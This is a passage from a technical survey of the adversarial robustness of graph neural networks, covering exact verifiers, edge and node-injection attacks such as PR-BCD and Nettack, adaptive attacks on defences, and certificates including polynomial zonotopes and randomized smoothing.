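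If the oracle cannot decide, the search picks an unknown edge and tries both changing it, which uses one unit of budget, and keeping it, which uses none. The oracle always gives a definite answer once the budget or the unknown edges run out, so the search is exact. In the worst case it makes about $2^{|F|+1}$ oracle calls.

The subset-sum network shows how the oracle can fail to rule out a flip that no deletion causes. Let the neighbours have values 3, 5, 8 and −12, and allow one deletion. With $a$ for their sum, the prediction flips if the score $\mathrm{ReLU}(a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a)$ drops below 1/2. The sum starts at 4, and one deletion can bring it as low as −4 or as high as 16. Each ReLU term can therefore be 0 for some deletion, so the bounds allow a score of 0. But no deletion makes both terms 0, and the lowest score that any deletion produces is 1. The search has to branch repeatedly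 and makes seven calls to cover five graphs, so trying every graph would have taken less computation.

The search needs fewer calls on trained networks. Lu and colleagues express the number of calls as $2^{\rho(|F|+1)}$ and report an average exponent $\rho$ of 0.29 for four-layer sum networks on Cora, among the cases that every version of their tool could solve. At this value, 20 fragile edges need about 70 calls instead of two million. The number of calls still grows exponentially, and 60 fragile edges would need over 200,000.

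Several refinements make the search faster. The most effective is to choose unknown edges near the target first, since they affect its prediction most. Without this rule, the average time on those Cora cases rose from 0.002 to 0.048 seconds. Another refinement is to multiply the neighbours' features by the weights before adding them up, so that the bounds treat each neighbour as either present or absent in all entries at once. The tool also stores intermediate results and recalculates only what an edge change affects. Without any of the refinements, the average time was 5.1 seconds. Tightening the bounds with the budget, which had greatly helped SCIP on graph classification, made almost no difference here.

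### Four layers, deletions only

Lu and colleagues compared the three tools on networks with four layers and 32 features per node in each hidden layer. They allowed only deletions and gave each tool 300 seconds per instance. The table shows how many Cora nodes each tool settled with sum aggregation and one fixed competing class.

| Deletions allowed | Nodes | RobLight | GNNev | SCIP-MPNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
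| 1 | 2,708 | 2,708 | 2,228 | 2,699 |
| 2 | 2,708 | 2,708 | 1,946 | 2,560 |
| 5 | 2,708 | 2,708 | 1,656 | 1,937 |
| 10 | 2,708 | 2,688 | 1,679 | 1,716 |
| Total | 10,832 | 10,812 | 7,509 | 8,912 |

RobLight took an average of 0.36 seconds on the instances it settled, compared with 27 seconds for GNNev and 54 for SCIP-MPNN on the instances they settled. RobLight also settled the most instances on CiteSeer and on three small graphs of university web pages. RobLight's developers made the comparison, but one of them, Chia-Hsuan Lu, also worked on GNNev, so they are unlikely to have set up that tool unfairly. Liu and colleagues had reported that GNNev outperformed existing tools on node classification with sum aggregation, but on these deeper networks it settled fewer instances than SCIP-MPNN on all five graphs.

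The results for a single deletion reflect the solvers' weakness as much as RobLight's strength. GNNev left 480 nodes undecided, although Cora has only 5,429 links and a single run of the network is enough to check each deletion. Translating the problem for a general-purpose solver can thus make an easy case hard. RobLight works much like plain enumeration when the budget is small, and its bounds save work when the budget is larger.

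The tools also disagree on some answers. With one deletion, RobLight found 194 Cora nodes whose predictions flip to the fixed class. GNNev found the same number among the nodes it settled, but SCIP-MPNN found only 158. SCIP-MPNN classified 2,541 nodes as robust and RobLight 2,514, so they disagree on at least 27 nodes. All three tools are exact in theory, so at least one gave wrong answers or solved a slightly different problem. The agreement between RobLight and GNNev suggests that SCIP-MPNN missed some flips, perhaps because of numerical tolerances. Running the network on the changed graphs would show whether those flips are real.

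Checking against only one fixed competing class makes predictions look much more robust than they are. If a change to any other class counts, one deletion is enough to flip each of 582 Cora nodes, rather than 194. Under this broader test, 79 per cent of nodes withstand any one deletion, 66 per cent withstand up to two and 54 per cent withstand up to five. RobLight also solved nearly all of these instances, with sum, mean and max aggregation.

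### Exact robustness radii

Because the search is fast, RobLight can also compute the robustness radius. It starts from a large budget and lowers the budget each time it finds a flip. Lu and colleagues report that, to their knowledge, no earlier tool could compute the radius exactly. The table shows their results for all 2,708 nodes of Cora, with four-layer networks, deletions only, all competing classes, and a limit of 600 seconds per node.

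| Robustness radius | Sum | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one deletion flips the prediction) | 580 | 529 | 535 |
| 1 | 349 | 330 | 356 |
| 2 | 172 | 178 | 212 |
| 3 | 94 | 82 | 97 |
| 4 | 39 | 37 | 47 |
| 5 or more | 10 | 14 | 37 |
| No deletions flip it | 1,447 | 1,520 | 1,422 |
| Undecided after 600 seconds | 17 | 18 | 2 |

With sum aggregation, 21 per cent of the predictions flip after a single deletion. (In the separate test with a budget of one, 582 predictions flipped, so two of those nodes are probably among the undecided ones.) Of the 1,244 nodes with a known finite radius, three quarters flip after one or two deletions. The largest radius on any of the five graphs was 11.

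More than half of the nodes never flip, however many edges the attacker deletes. Some of these nodes are papers with no incoming links. The networks pass messages only along the direction of a link, so these papers receive no messages and no deletion can affect them. Other nodes may have features that determine the class on their own. A node that never flips under deletions could still flip if the attacker added edges. Allowing additions can only lower a radius, so the figures in the table are upper limits for an attacker who can do both.

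The three columns are similar, but they come from separately trained networks, so they do not show that one kind of aggregation is safer than another.

### Where exact computation stops

Edge additions are the main obstacle on large graphs, because a new edge can bring any node into the target's neighbourhood. Hojny and colleagues considered the resulting problem too large to solve on graphs of about 3,000 nodes. Lu and colleagues also tested node classification with deletions only, although RobLight accepts additions.

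Exact computation that allows edge additions is feasible on small graphs. Lu and colleagues tested four-layer networks on MUTAG and ENZYMES with up to five changed edges and a limit of 600 seconds per instance. With sum aggregation and one fixed competing class, RobLight settled all 1,128 MUTAG instances and 3,385 of the 3,600 ENZYMES instances, while SCIP-MPNN settled 478 and 672. But only 58 of the MUTAG instances were robust. The search can stop once it finds a change that flips the prediction, whereas proving robustness requires ruling out every allowed change, so the high success rate partly reflects how fragile these networks are. On ENZYMES, RobLight averaged 38 seconds for robust instances and 16 seconds across all the instances it settled.

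The depth and width of the network are also limited. Lu and colleagues knew of no exact results for networks with more than four layers or more than 32 features per hidden layer. RobLight can run on deeper networks for graph classification, but Lu and colleagues published no comparison because the other tools timed out on every example.

Exact computation also depends on the type of network and the type of change. The three verifiers cover networks that take sums, means or maximums over neighbours. They do not cover attention weights or the degree scaling of the GCN. RobLight keeps all features fixed, while GNNev allows features and edges to change together. On graphs with thousands of nodes, only the PageRank model has exact answers when edges can be added between any two nodes, and only without a global budget.

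## Attack searches as evidence of sensitivity

Exact verifiers do not finish on large graphs when an attacker can add edges, so most of the evidence in this setting comes from attacks. An attack searches only a tiny part of the perturbation set for a graph that changes the prediction.

An attack that flips a prediction with three edge changes proves that the robustness radius is at most 2. A failed attack does not prove that the prediction is robust, as Liu and colleagues emphasise, because the search may have skipped a graph that flips it. Greedy deletion, for example, missed the two deletions that bring the score of the node with neighbours 3, 5, 6 and −6 down to 0.

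Attacks therefore give upper limits on robustness. When several attacks target the same node, only the most damaging result matters.

### Greedy search on a simplified model

The 2018 attack Nettack avoids the difficulty of ReLU by leaving it out. It replaces the GCN with a linear stand-in, called a surrogate, whose class scores are

$$Z = \hat{A}^2 X W,$$

where $\hat{A}$ is the adjacency matrix scaled by node degrees and $W$ holds the weights. The margin of a target $t$ between classes $y$ and $c$ is then

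$$m = \sum_u (\hat{A}^2)_{tu}\, r_u, \qquad r_u = x_u^{\top}(w_y - w_c).$$

As in the PageRank model, every $r_u$ is fixed and the edges determine only the weights. Nettack calculates the new margin for every allowed flip, makes the flip that lowers it most, and repeats this on the changed graph until the budget runs out. The real network then classifies the result.

The surrogate may rank edges differently from the real network, and a greedy search never undoes an earlier choice. However, the first $k$ flips of a long greedy run are also the greedy attack for a budget of $k$, so one run covers every smaller budget.

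Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, also tried the greedy search without a surrogate, running the actual network on every graph one flip away. This brute-force search was their most effective against single nodes, and more sophisticated methods rarely beat it. With a budget of one edge, it finds the exact worst case because it tries every allowed graph.

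### Gradients on fractional edges

Trying every flip is slow. The Fast Gradient Attack (FGA) instead computes the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the adjacency matrix, which estimates the effect of each possible flip, and flips the node pairs with the largest estimates. These estimates may be inaccurate because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, while a flip adds or removes a whole edge.

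Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Kaidi Xu and colleagues applied to graphs in 2019, takes many small steps instead. It gives each node pair a number $p_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. A missing edge gets the weight $p_{ij}$ and an existing edge the weight $1 - p_{ij}$, so the network runs on a graph with fractional edges. Each step moves the numbers in the direction that increases the loss, then shrinks them until their sum is at most the budget $\Delta$. At the end, PGD treats the numbers as probabilities, draws several ordinary graphs from them and keeps the most damaging one within the budget.

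This rounding can lose everything the search has gained. In the earlier example, a node has neighbours 3, 5, 8 and −12, and its score, the absolute value of their sum, starts at 4. Halving the weight of the edge to the 8 lowers the score to 0, the lowest possible value. Rounding that weight up restores the original score of 4, and rounding it down removes the edge, which makes the sum −4 and the score 4 again. The best deletion of a whole edge, to either the 3 or the 5, lowers the score to 1.

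### Random blocks for large graphs

PGD needs a number for every node pair, so its memory use grows with $n^2$. On PubMed, with 19,717 nodes, an attack of this kind takes around 20 GB. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, reduced this with projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which works on a random block of $b$ node pairs at a time. The update is

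$$p \;\leftarrow\; \Pi_{\Delta}\big(p + \alpha\, \nabla_p\, \mathcal{L}(f(A \oplus p,\, X),\, y)\big),$$

where $p$ holds only the $b$ numbers in the current block, $\alpha$ is the step size, $\oplus$ applies the fractional flips to the graph, and $\Pi_\Delta$ is the shrinking step from PGD.

After each update, the method replaces the pairs whose number has fallen to zero with new random pairs. If more than half of the pairs are still above zero, it also discards those with the lowest numbers until half the block is free. This keeps the promising pairs while the search tries new ones. In a final phase, the block stays fixed and the step size shrinks. GR-BCD, the greedy variant, makes whole flips instead of fractional ones. It was the strongest attack in the block-model experiments of Gosch and colleagues.

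The extra memory grows with $b$ instead of $n^2$. The table compares the size of a full adjacency matrix with that of a list of edges. Its last three columns give the share of targeted nodes whose predictions PR-BCD flipped in a GCN, with budgets set relative to each node's degree.

| Graph | Nodes | Full matrix | Edge list | 25% of degree | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2,800 | 36 MB | 0.17 MB | 38% | 65% | 96% |
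| CiteSeer | 3,300 | 44 MB | 0.09 MB | 42% | 66% | 85% |
| PubMed | 19,700 | 1.6 GB | 1.8 MB | – | – | – |
| arXiv | 169,300 | 115 GB | 23 MB | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Products | 2.4 million | 24 TB | 2.5 GB | – | – | – |
| Papers100M | 111 million | 49 PB | 32 GB | – | – | – |

On Products, a graph of goods that customers buy together, changing about 2 per cent of the edges pushed accuracy below 60 per cent, roughly what a network that ignores the edges achieves. On Papers100M, an attack on single nodes was tested against a GNN based on PageRank. Allowed to change edges numbering up to a quarter of each node's degree, it flipped the predictions for around 90 per cent of the attacked nodes and needed less than 11 GB of memory.

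The larger graphs look more fragile, but they differ in more than size. Nodes average about 14 links in the arXiv graph and about 4 in Cora, so a limit of a quarter of a node's degree usually allows more changes on arXiv. The arXiv graph also has 40 classes instead of seven, so each prediction has more classes it could change to.

PR-BCD searches only a small share of the node pairs in a large graph. The arXiv graph has 14.3 billion pairs, and a block of a million, replaced completely 500 times, would cover only 3.5 per cent of them. Block size hardly mattered on small graphs but did on larger ones, where running the search for longer partly made up for a small block.

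### One budget for the whole graph

A targeted attack has a budget for a single node, while a graph-wide attack divides one budget among all nodes, so the resulting percentages are not comparable. If every node had its own budget of half its degree, the changes would add up to the number of edges, because each edge counts towards the degrees of two nodes. In their graph-wide test on Cora-ML, Geisler and colleagues allowed a tenth of that number. PR-BCD lowered the GCN's accuracy from 82.7 to 64.5 per cent, and ordinary PGD lowered it to 66.2 per cent, so working in blocks did not weaken the attack on this graph.

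When nodes share a budget, the choice of which ones to attack depends on the loss that the search maximises. The usual loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the true class. Lowering the true class's score raises this loss at a rate of $1 - p_y$. The rate is highest for nodes with a low $p_y$, many of which the network already misclassifies. Attacking those misclassified nodes raises the loss without lowering the accuracy, which Geisler and colleagues often saw on large graphs.

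The table gives the rate for three nodes in a two-class problem, under cross-entropy and three alternatives.

| Loss | Wrong (margin −3) | Barely right (margin 0.2) | Clearly right (margin 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Tanh margin | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

The Carlini-Wagner loss, which comes from work on images, ignores nodes that are already misclassified but treats all the others alike. In the worst case, an attack with this loss uses its whole budget on nodes that the network classifies confidently and flips none of them. Geisler and colleagues proposed two other losses. One of them, masked cross-entropy, averages only over the nodes that the network still classifies correctly. In a greedy attack on PubMed, it lowered accuracy by about twice as much as ordinary cross-entropy.

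It hardly helped PGD, however. Once a node flips, it drops out of the masked loss, so the edges that flipped it no longer gain weight and the shrinking step reduces them. The node can then flip back. The tanh margin,

$$\tanh\Big(\max_{c \ne y} z_c - z_y\Big),$$

where $z_c$ is the score of class $c$, avoids this. It is steepest at the decision boundary and flattens out on both sides, so the search pushes a node slightly past the boundary before the incentive fades.

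Some attacks do not use a classification loss. *PEANUT* (2026) directly calculates which perturbation, up to a given size, most changes the output of a linear two-layer model, although that perturbation may not flip any prediction.

### Attacks designed for the defence

A defence is a change to the graph, the training or the architecture that is meant to make a GNN less sensitive. Until 2022, researchers nearly always tested new defences by attacking an ordinary GCN and feeding the resulting graph to the defended network. This test gives little evidence about the defended network's sensitivity, because attacks on a GCN tend to add edges between dissimilar nodes. A defence that deletes such edges will pass, even if it is just as sensitive to edges between similar nodes.

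Mujkanovic and colleagues studied attack searches that take the defence into account. They sorted 49 published defences into categories and picked seven, usually the most cited in each category, before running any experiments.

| Defence | How it works |
|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features |
| SVD-GCN | replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation |
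| ProGNN | learns a cleaned graph along with the network's weights |
| GRAND | trains for consistent predictions on randomly altered inputs |
| GNNGuard | filters edges in every layer by the similarity of their endpoints |
| RGCN | represents nodes as probability distributions and gives uncertain features less weight |
| Soft-Median-GDC | replaces the usual average over neighbours with a soft median |

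An adaptive attack runs its search on the defended model, with full knowledge of how the defence works. Some defences contain steps with no usable gradient, such as a hard filter. The team replaced these steps with smooth approximations during the search but always tested the final graph on the complete defence. They also tuned the settings of each defence, and of the ordinary GCN, to make them as robust as possible without losing accuracy.

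The tests used Cora-ML and CiteSeer, with changes made to the graph before and after training. Graph-wide attacks had budgets of up to 15 per cent of the edges. For targeted attacks, the team chose 120 nodes of varied degree in each of five data splits and allowed up to twice as many changes as the node's degree, which is enough to change what the correct label is for many nodes. They summarised robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against budget. For graph-wide attacks, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores the edges.

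Adaptive attacks reduced this area by 40 per cent on average compared with attacks transferred from a GCN, which is a relative reduction in area and not a 40-point drop in accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in 85 per cent of cases. Under graph-wide attacks, almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others did about as well. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than their developers had reported.

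SVD-GCN's accuracy fell the most. In the tests by Geisler and colleagues, it was still at least 71.9 per cent on Cora-ML after attacks transferred from a GCN had changed 10 per cent of the edges. The adaptive attack brought it below 24 per cent by changing 2 per cent of the edges. The two studies trained on different splits, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. The low-rank approximation removes most of the edges that an attack on a GCN would add, whereas the adaptive attack searched for edges that the approximation would keep.

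Adaptive attacks are still searches and can miss the worst case, so even these lower figures may be too high. The study also covered only seven defences on two small citation graphs and left out defences based on adversarial training.

### Newer tests of attacks and defences

Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, reran seven attack methods in over 453,000 experiments on six graphs, using the same data splits and model selection for each method. One was their own simple baseline, L¹D-RND, which picks edges by the degree and features of their endpoints, without gradients or a surrogate model. The table gives the percentage of target nodes whose predicted class each attack changed with a single edge change after training. SGA is a gradient attack that searches only the target's surroundings, and GOttack groups nodes by their structural position. In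 the Squirrel graph, unlike in Cora, neighbours often belong to different classes.

| Attack | GCN on Cora | GNNGuard on Cora | GCN on Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L¹D-RND | 13.2 | 6.3 | 24.9 |
| FGA | 27.9 | 6.7 | 62.4 |
| Nettack | 29.6 | 6.8 | 1.9 |
| PGD | 29.3 | 6.8 | 47.7 |
| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 8.1 | 69.9 |
| SGA | 26.3 | 8.4 | 52.0 |
| GOttack | 28.5 | 8.4 | 13.3 |

On Squirrel, PR-BCD flipped the GCN's predictions for 70 per cent of its targets by changing a single edge, whereas Nettack flipped very few. On Cora, the attacks other than the baseline differ by only six points. An attack that works well on citation graphs can therefore miss nearly all the vulnerable targets on another kind of graph.

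GNNGuard cuts the success of every attack on Cora to below 9 per cent, which appears to contradict the finding of Mujkanovic and colleagues. However, Ngo and colleagues computed most of these attacks on an undefended surrogate and excluded attacks tailored to a defence from their benchmark. They did run PR-BCD directly on defended models and found only marginal differences. This is some evidence for the defences, but Mujkanovic and colleagues had warned that a standard gradient attack can be weak unless it is adjusted to the defence.

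The baseline's results also suggest that the searches are weak. Across defended models on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, L¹D-RND achieved the highest success rate in 19 of the 45 settings where the graph was changed after training. When a crude rule does as well as an optimised search, the search is probably selecting the wrong edges. On Chameleon, another graph with mixed neighbourhoods, GNNGuard was perfectly robust because it deleted every edge, which makes over-robustness likely.

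The 2022 finding has therefore not been overturned, though newer defences have rarely been tested as thoroughly. *GPromptShield* (2026) still describes existing defences as vulnerable to adaptive attacks, because most of these defences detect added edges by one particular property.

Ngo and colleagues also criticise the usual choice of target nodes, which includes few nodes of high degree. In undefended networks, attacks changed the predictions for only 5 to 28 per cent of the high-degree nodes. This share depends on the attack budget. Ngo and colleagues allowed one to five changes per node whatever its degree, whereas Mujkanovic and colleagues scaled the budget with the degree and found that the number of changes needed is usually proportional to the degree. A node with 50 neighbours easily withstands one new edge, but it isn't necessarily more robust than a node with fewer neighbours when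 20 per cent of its neighbourhood changes.

The ranking of attacks isn't settled. On the arXiv graph, Geisler and colleagues found PR-BCD much stronger than SGA. With a budget of a quarter of each target's degree, PR-BCD flipped 92 per cent of GCN targets and SGA flipped 58 per cent. Ngo and colleagues found the reverse on the same graph, with 23 per cent for PR-BCD and 37 per cent for SGA after one edge change. The two studies used different budgets, and Geisler and colleagues attacked the tested network directly, while Ngo and colleagues used a surrogate. Only three of the seven attacks finished on this graph within the 120-hour limit.

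### The distance to the true worst case

These comparisons rank attacks against each other. Fang and colleagues, for example, compare their three 2025 edge attacks with Nettack, FGA and SGA. If a new attack ranks higher, the older ones missed something, but the ranking doesn't show how much the new one misses. With exact radii like those Lu and colleagues computed for Cora, researchers could measure this for deletions by running the attacks on the same trained networks and counting the flips they fail to find. Such a comparison would take few resources, and the lack of one is a gap in the evidence.

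With a budget of one edge, the brute-force search could replace the verifier. Even at this budget, an established attack missed almost all flips on Squirrel. At larger budgets, errors can also build up from one choice to the next.

The worst-case change is sometimes easier to find for features than for edges. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) derives the optimal continuous feature change for a GCN when the measure of damage is linear. The solution distributes the change over the nodes according to their degrees, and computing it takes one eigendecomposition instead of a search. It does not extend to adding or removing edges.

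### Injected nodes

Node injection leaves all existing edges and features as they are. As *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) defines it, the changed graph has the matrices

$$A' = \begin{pmatrix} A & B \\ B^{\top} & O \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{pmatrix} X \\ X_{\text{new}} \end{pmatrix},$$

where $B$ links old nodes to new ones and $O$ holds the links among the new nodes. The search chooses $B$ and usually $X_{\text{new}}$. Injection cannot remove a neighbour that supports the correct class, only outweigh it. In return, the new neighbours can have features that no existing node has.

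Injection can also be targeted or graph-wide. *GANI* (2022) sets up the graph-wide version as a training-time change meant to lower overall accuracy.

Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, reduce node injection to changing edges. They add real nodes from other graphs in the dataset to the graph under attack, initially unconnected. Connecting one of these nodes injects it, and any that remain unconnected are removed at the end. PR-BCD can then run almost unchanged, and the edge budget also limits the number of new nodes. Since the features come from real nodes, nobody has to decide whether invented features are plausible.

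### Graph transformers

Foth and colleagues developed this method to test graph transformers, in which every node can use information directly from every other node, not just its neighbours. Most of these models get information about the edges from positional encodings, which are numbers that describe a node's place in the graph, such as its distance to other nodes. Distances are whole numbers, so they have no useful gradient, and attacks like PGD don't work on them directly.

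The team therefore built smooth versions that give the same outputs as the original models on every ordinary graph. In Graphormer, for instance, each distance has its own learned value, and the smooth version interpolates between them, so a distance of 2.3 gets 70 per cent of the value for 2 and 30 per cent of the value for 3. An edge with probability $p$ has length $1/p$, so an edge with probability 0.1 is ten steps long and rarely creates a shortcut.

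One study tested five transformers on 50 graphs from each dataset, changing the graphs after training. On CLUSTER, where the task is to assign the nodes of an artificial graph to six groups, the transformers withstood small numbers of changes better than message-passing networks did. Each group has only one labelled node, and most of the harmful changes involved edges to these six nodes. Cutting or redirecting those edges removes much of the information that any model would need. On Reddit discussion threads, all the models that trained successfully lost accuracy at a similar rate.

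The differences were greatest for fake-news detection. Each graph in this task is a tree of retweets, and the attack could only add users in ways that kept it a tree. Changing 2 per cent of the edges halved the accuracy of some transformers. In the larger of the two datasets, the average tree has 58 nodes, so this is about one edge. A GCN was considerably more robust than some of the transformers, but one transformer, SAN, was also surprisingly robust.

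SAN's result may partly reflect a weak search. On the Reddit threads, the attack designed for SAN did less damage than one transferred from a GCN, possibly because the smooth version of SAN's encoding is only approximate. On the fake-news data, perturbed graphs computed for one transformer also sometimes harmed another more than the adaptive attack designed for that second model. Edge changes and node injection were tested on different datasets, so the results do not show which is more damaging. They also do not show whether transformers are more or less sensitive than message-passing networks, because the order changed between datasets.

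## Certificates that bound the worst case without computing it

Most certificates use a lower bound on the worst-case margin. If the bound is positive, no allowed change flips the prediction. If it is negative, either some change flips the prediction or the bound is too loose to rule one out, as it was for the node with neighbours 3, 5, 8 and −12. A failed certificate therefore does not prove that a prediction is fragile, just as a failed attack does not prove that it is robust. When the bound is negative, an exact verifier would keep searching, but a certification method stops and leaves the node undecided.

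An attack gives an upper bound on the robustness radius, and a certificate gives a lower bound. If an attack flips a prediction with six changes and a certificate guarantees that no set of two or fewer changes can flip it, the radius is between 2 and 5.

### Relaxing the network and the perturbation set

One way to get a lower bound is to relax the problem by minimising the margin over a larger set that is easier to search. Bojchevski and Günnemann do this for a global budget in the PageRank model, and *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) does the same for a GCN whose node features can change.

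Edges are harder to relax than features because they determine how the network mixes its messages. Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks under Structure Perturbations*, consider only edge deletions, with a local budget $q$ and a global budget $Q$. They assume that an attacker may already have inserted edges into the observed graph, so deleting edges can recover the unknown clean graph. If no allowed set of deletions changes the prediction, the inserted edges did not change it either. The certificate does not cover edges added later.

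Their method relaxes the problem in three places. The simplest is the ReLU, which they replace with linear inequalities. The next is the GCN's scaling of messages. A message between nodes $i$ and $j$ has the weight

$$\hat A_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}},$$

where $d_i$ is the degree of node $i$, so deleting any other edge at $i$ or $j$ raises it. Zügner and Günnemann let the solver choose the weights directly, within limits that the budgets imply. If both nodes have four neighbours and $q = 1$, the weight is 0.2 at first, rises to 0.25 if each node loses another edge, and falls to 0 if the edge between them goes. The solver may choose any value from 0 to 0.25, although only four values in that range can occur in a real graph.

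The second layer still multiplies these weights by node vectors that depend on the same weights, and a standard linear relaxation of such products is loose. Zügner and Günnemann instead use branch and bound, which divides the range of the variables into smaller pieces and solves a linear programme for each. They stop as soon as the lower bound rises above zero, which certifies the node, or the upper bound falls below zero, which leaves its robustness undecided because the relaxed problem's weights may not correspond to any graph. Branching therefore removes the looseness of the products but not that of the other two steps.

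On Cora-ML, the method stopped within 50 iterations in about 80 per cent of cases. It certified up to twice as many nodes as the standard linear relaxation. According to Zügner and Günnemann, changing a single edge can still alter the predicted class of up to 11 per cent of nodes.

For graph classification, Jin, Shi and colleagues (2020) derive a bound from Lagrange duality in *Certified Robustness of Graph Convolution Networks for Graph Classification under Topological Attacks*. This technique replaces difficult constraints with penalties for violating them, and any non-negative penalty weight gives a valid lower bound. Their certificate handles local and global budgets together. However, Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2024) point out in *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features* that it applies to networks that average over neighbours, not to those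 with the usual GCN scaling.

### Polynomial zonotopes

Ladner and colleagues handle networks with the usual scaling and several layers, and they allow edges and features to change at once. They give each fragile edge a weight anywhere between 0 and 1 and compute a set that contains every output the network could produce. If the set contains no output with a different class, the prediction is robust. They set no budget, so the certificate covers all $2^{|F|}$ combinations of fragile edges.

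Simple ranges would make this set far too large. Suppose that one fragile edge with weight $w$ affects a score in two ways, by $5w$ and by $-4w$. The total effect is $w$, which lies between 0 and 1. A method that records only the range of each part, 0 to 5 and −4 to 0, concludes that the total lies between −4 and 5. A polynomial zonotope avoids this by keeping the variables in the calculation. It is a set of the form

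$$\Big\{\, c + \sum_i \Big(\prod_k \alpha_k^{E_{ki}}\Big)\, g_i + \sum_j \beta_j\, h_j \;:\; \alpha_k, \beta_j \in [-1, 1] \Big\},$$

where $c$, $g_i$ and $h_j$ are fixed vectors and the exponents $E_{ki}$ are whole numbers. Each fragile edge has its own $\alpha_k$, which reappears wherever that edge has an effect, so that opposite effects can cancel. The $\beta_j$ stand for approximation errors. Multiplying two such sets gives another set of the same form, so the message-passing products add no error of their own.

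The method's errors come from approximating the activation functions and the inverse square root of the degrees. It replaces each of these curves with a polynomial and adds a margin that covers the difference. For a node that may have one or two neighbours, a straight line through the two end values misses the inverse square root by up to 0.010, compared with 0.0003 for a node with nine or ten neighbours. Ladner and colleagues suspect that this is one reason their method certified fewer of the small ENZYMES graphs than of the larger PROTEINS graphs.

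For a network with $K$ layers and $|F|$ fragile edges, the number of terms in the output set grows at most as $|F|^{3K}$. This is polynomial in $|F|$, but with three layers the exponent is 9, so doubling the number of fragile edges can multiply the number of terms by 512. The method's polynomial running time doesn't contradict the hardness proofs, because the method may leave robust predictions undecided.

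The experiments used networks with 64 features per node in each hidden layer, and most had three layers. Ladner and colleagues always kept enough edges fixed to connect the graph, and made some of the others fragile. The method certified almost all of the sampled PROTEINS graphs, which have up to 238 nodes, and most of the sampled nodes of Cora. Its running time stayed low even where checking every combination of deletions quickly became infeasible. But the tests covered only deletions. On the protein data, a feature change of 0.001 was already close to the limit, and larger changes made counterexamples easy to find.

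### Randomized smoothing

The methods so far certify the network as it is. Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from it and certifies that one instead. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation*, write the graph as a list $s$ of zeros and ones, one entry for each node pair that an attacker could change. Random noise keeps each entry with probability $\beta$ and flips it otherwise. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that the original network $f$ gives most often on the noisy graphs:

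$$g(s) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr\big(f(s \oplus \varepsilon) = c\big),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the noise and $\oplus$ flips the entries that it marks.

The certificate works because the noisy versions of the original and attacked graphs overlap. In an example with two classes and $\beta = 0.9$, an attacker flips one entry. The other entries have the same distribution in both noisy graphs, so only the attacked entry matters.

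| Attacked entry after the noise | Probability, original graph | Probability, attacked graph |
|---|---|---|
| has its original value | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| has the opposite value | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Suppose that the top class has probability 0.95 on the original graph. We know nothing else about $f$, so we have to assume the least favourable way to distribute this probability over the noisy graphs. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result on statistical tests, identifies it. The top class first takes all the graphs in the upper row, which lose most of their probability under the attack, and then takes its remaining 0.05 from the lower row. Graphs in the upper row have a total probability of only 0.1 after the attack, while those in the lower row become nine times as probable. The top class therefore keeps a probability of at least

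$$0.1 + 0.05 \times 9 = 0.55.$$

This is more than half, so the attacker cannot flip the smoothed prediction. With a starting probability of 0.94, the bound is 0.1 + 0.04 × 9 = 0.46, which is too low to establish whether the attacker can flip it.

It may still be robust. If $f$ ignores the attacked entry, the top class has probability 0.94 before and after the attack. Wang and colleagues prove that the bound is tight: for some base classifier with the same probabilities, the prediction does flip beyond it. No better bound can therefore be derived from those probabilities alone, but the actual network may behave very differently from that classifier.

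For $k$ attacked entries, we group the noisy graphs by how many of those entries the noise flips, then fill the groups in the same order. The next table gives the threshold that the top class's probability must exceed, again with two classes.

| Entries the attacker flips | Noise keeps 90% of entries | Noise keeps 70% of entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 78.6% |
| 2 | 99.4% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 99.93% | 90.6% |
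| 5 | 99.999% | 97.1% |

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a real GNN, so Wang and colleagues estimate them from random samples, with 99.9 per cent confidence. The number of samples limits what they can certify. If all 10,000 samples for a paper in Cora give the same class, they show only that that class's probability is at least 99.91 per cent. This bound is enough to certify the prediction against two changed edges, but not three, at $\beta = 0.9$, and against 14 at $\beta = 0.7$.

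The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test nodes that the classifier gets right and whose certificate covers a given number of changes. On Cora, with 50,000 samples, a smoothed GCN reached 55 per cent for five changes, 50 per cent for ten and 49 per cent for 15. The tests, on 100 nodes, allowed changes and added noise only to the target node's own connections, although Wang and colleagues describe the changes as being anywhere in the graph. At their default of $\beta = 0.7$, the noise gives an average paper about 810 false links and leaves it about three real ones, so the real links can contribute little.

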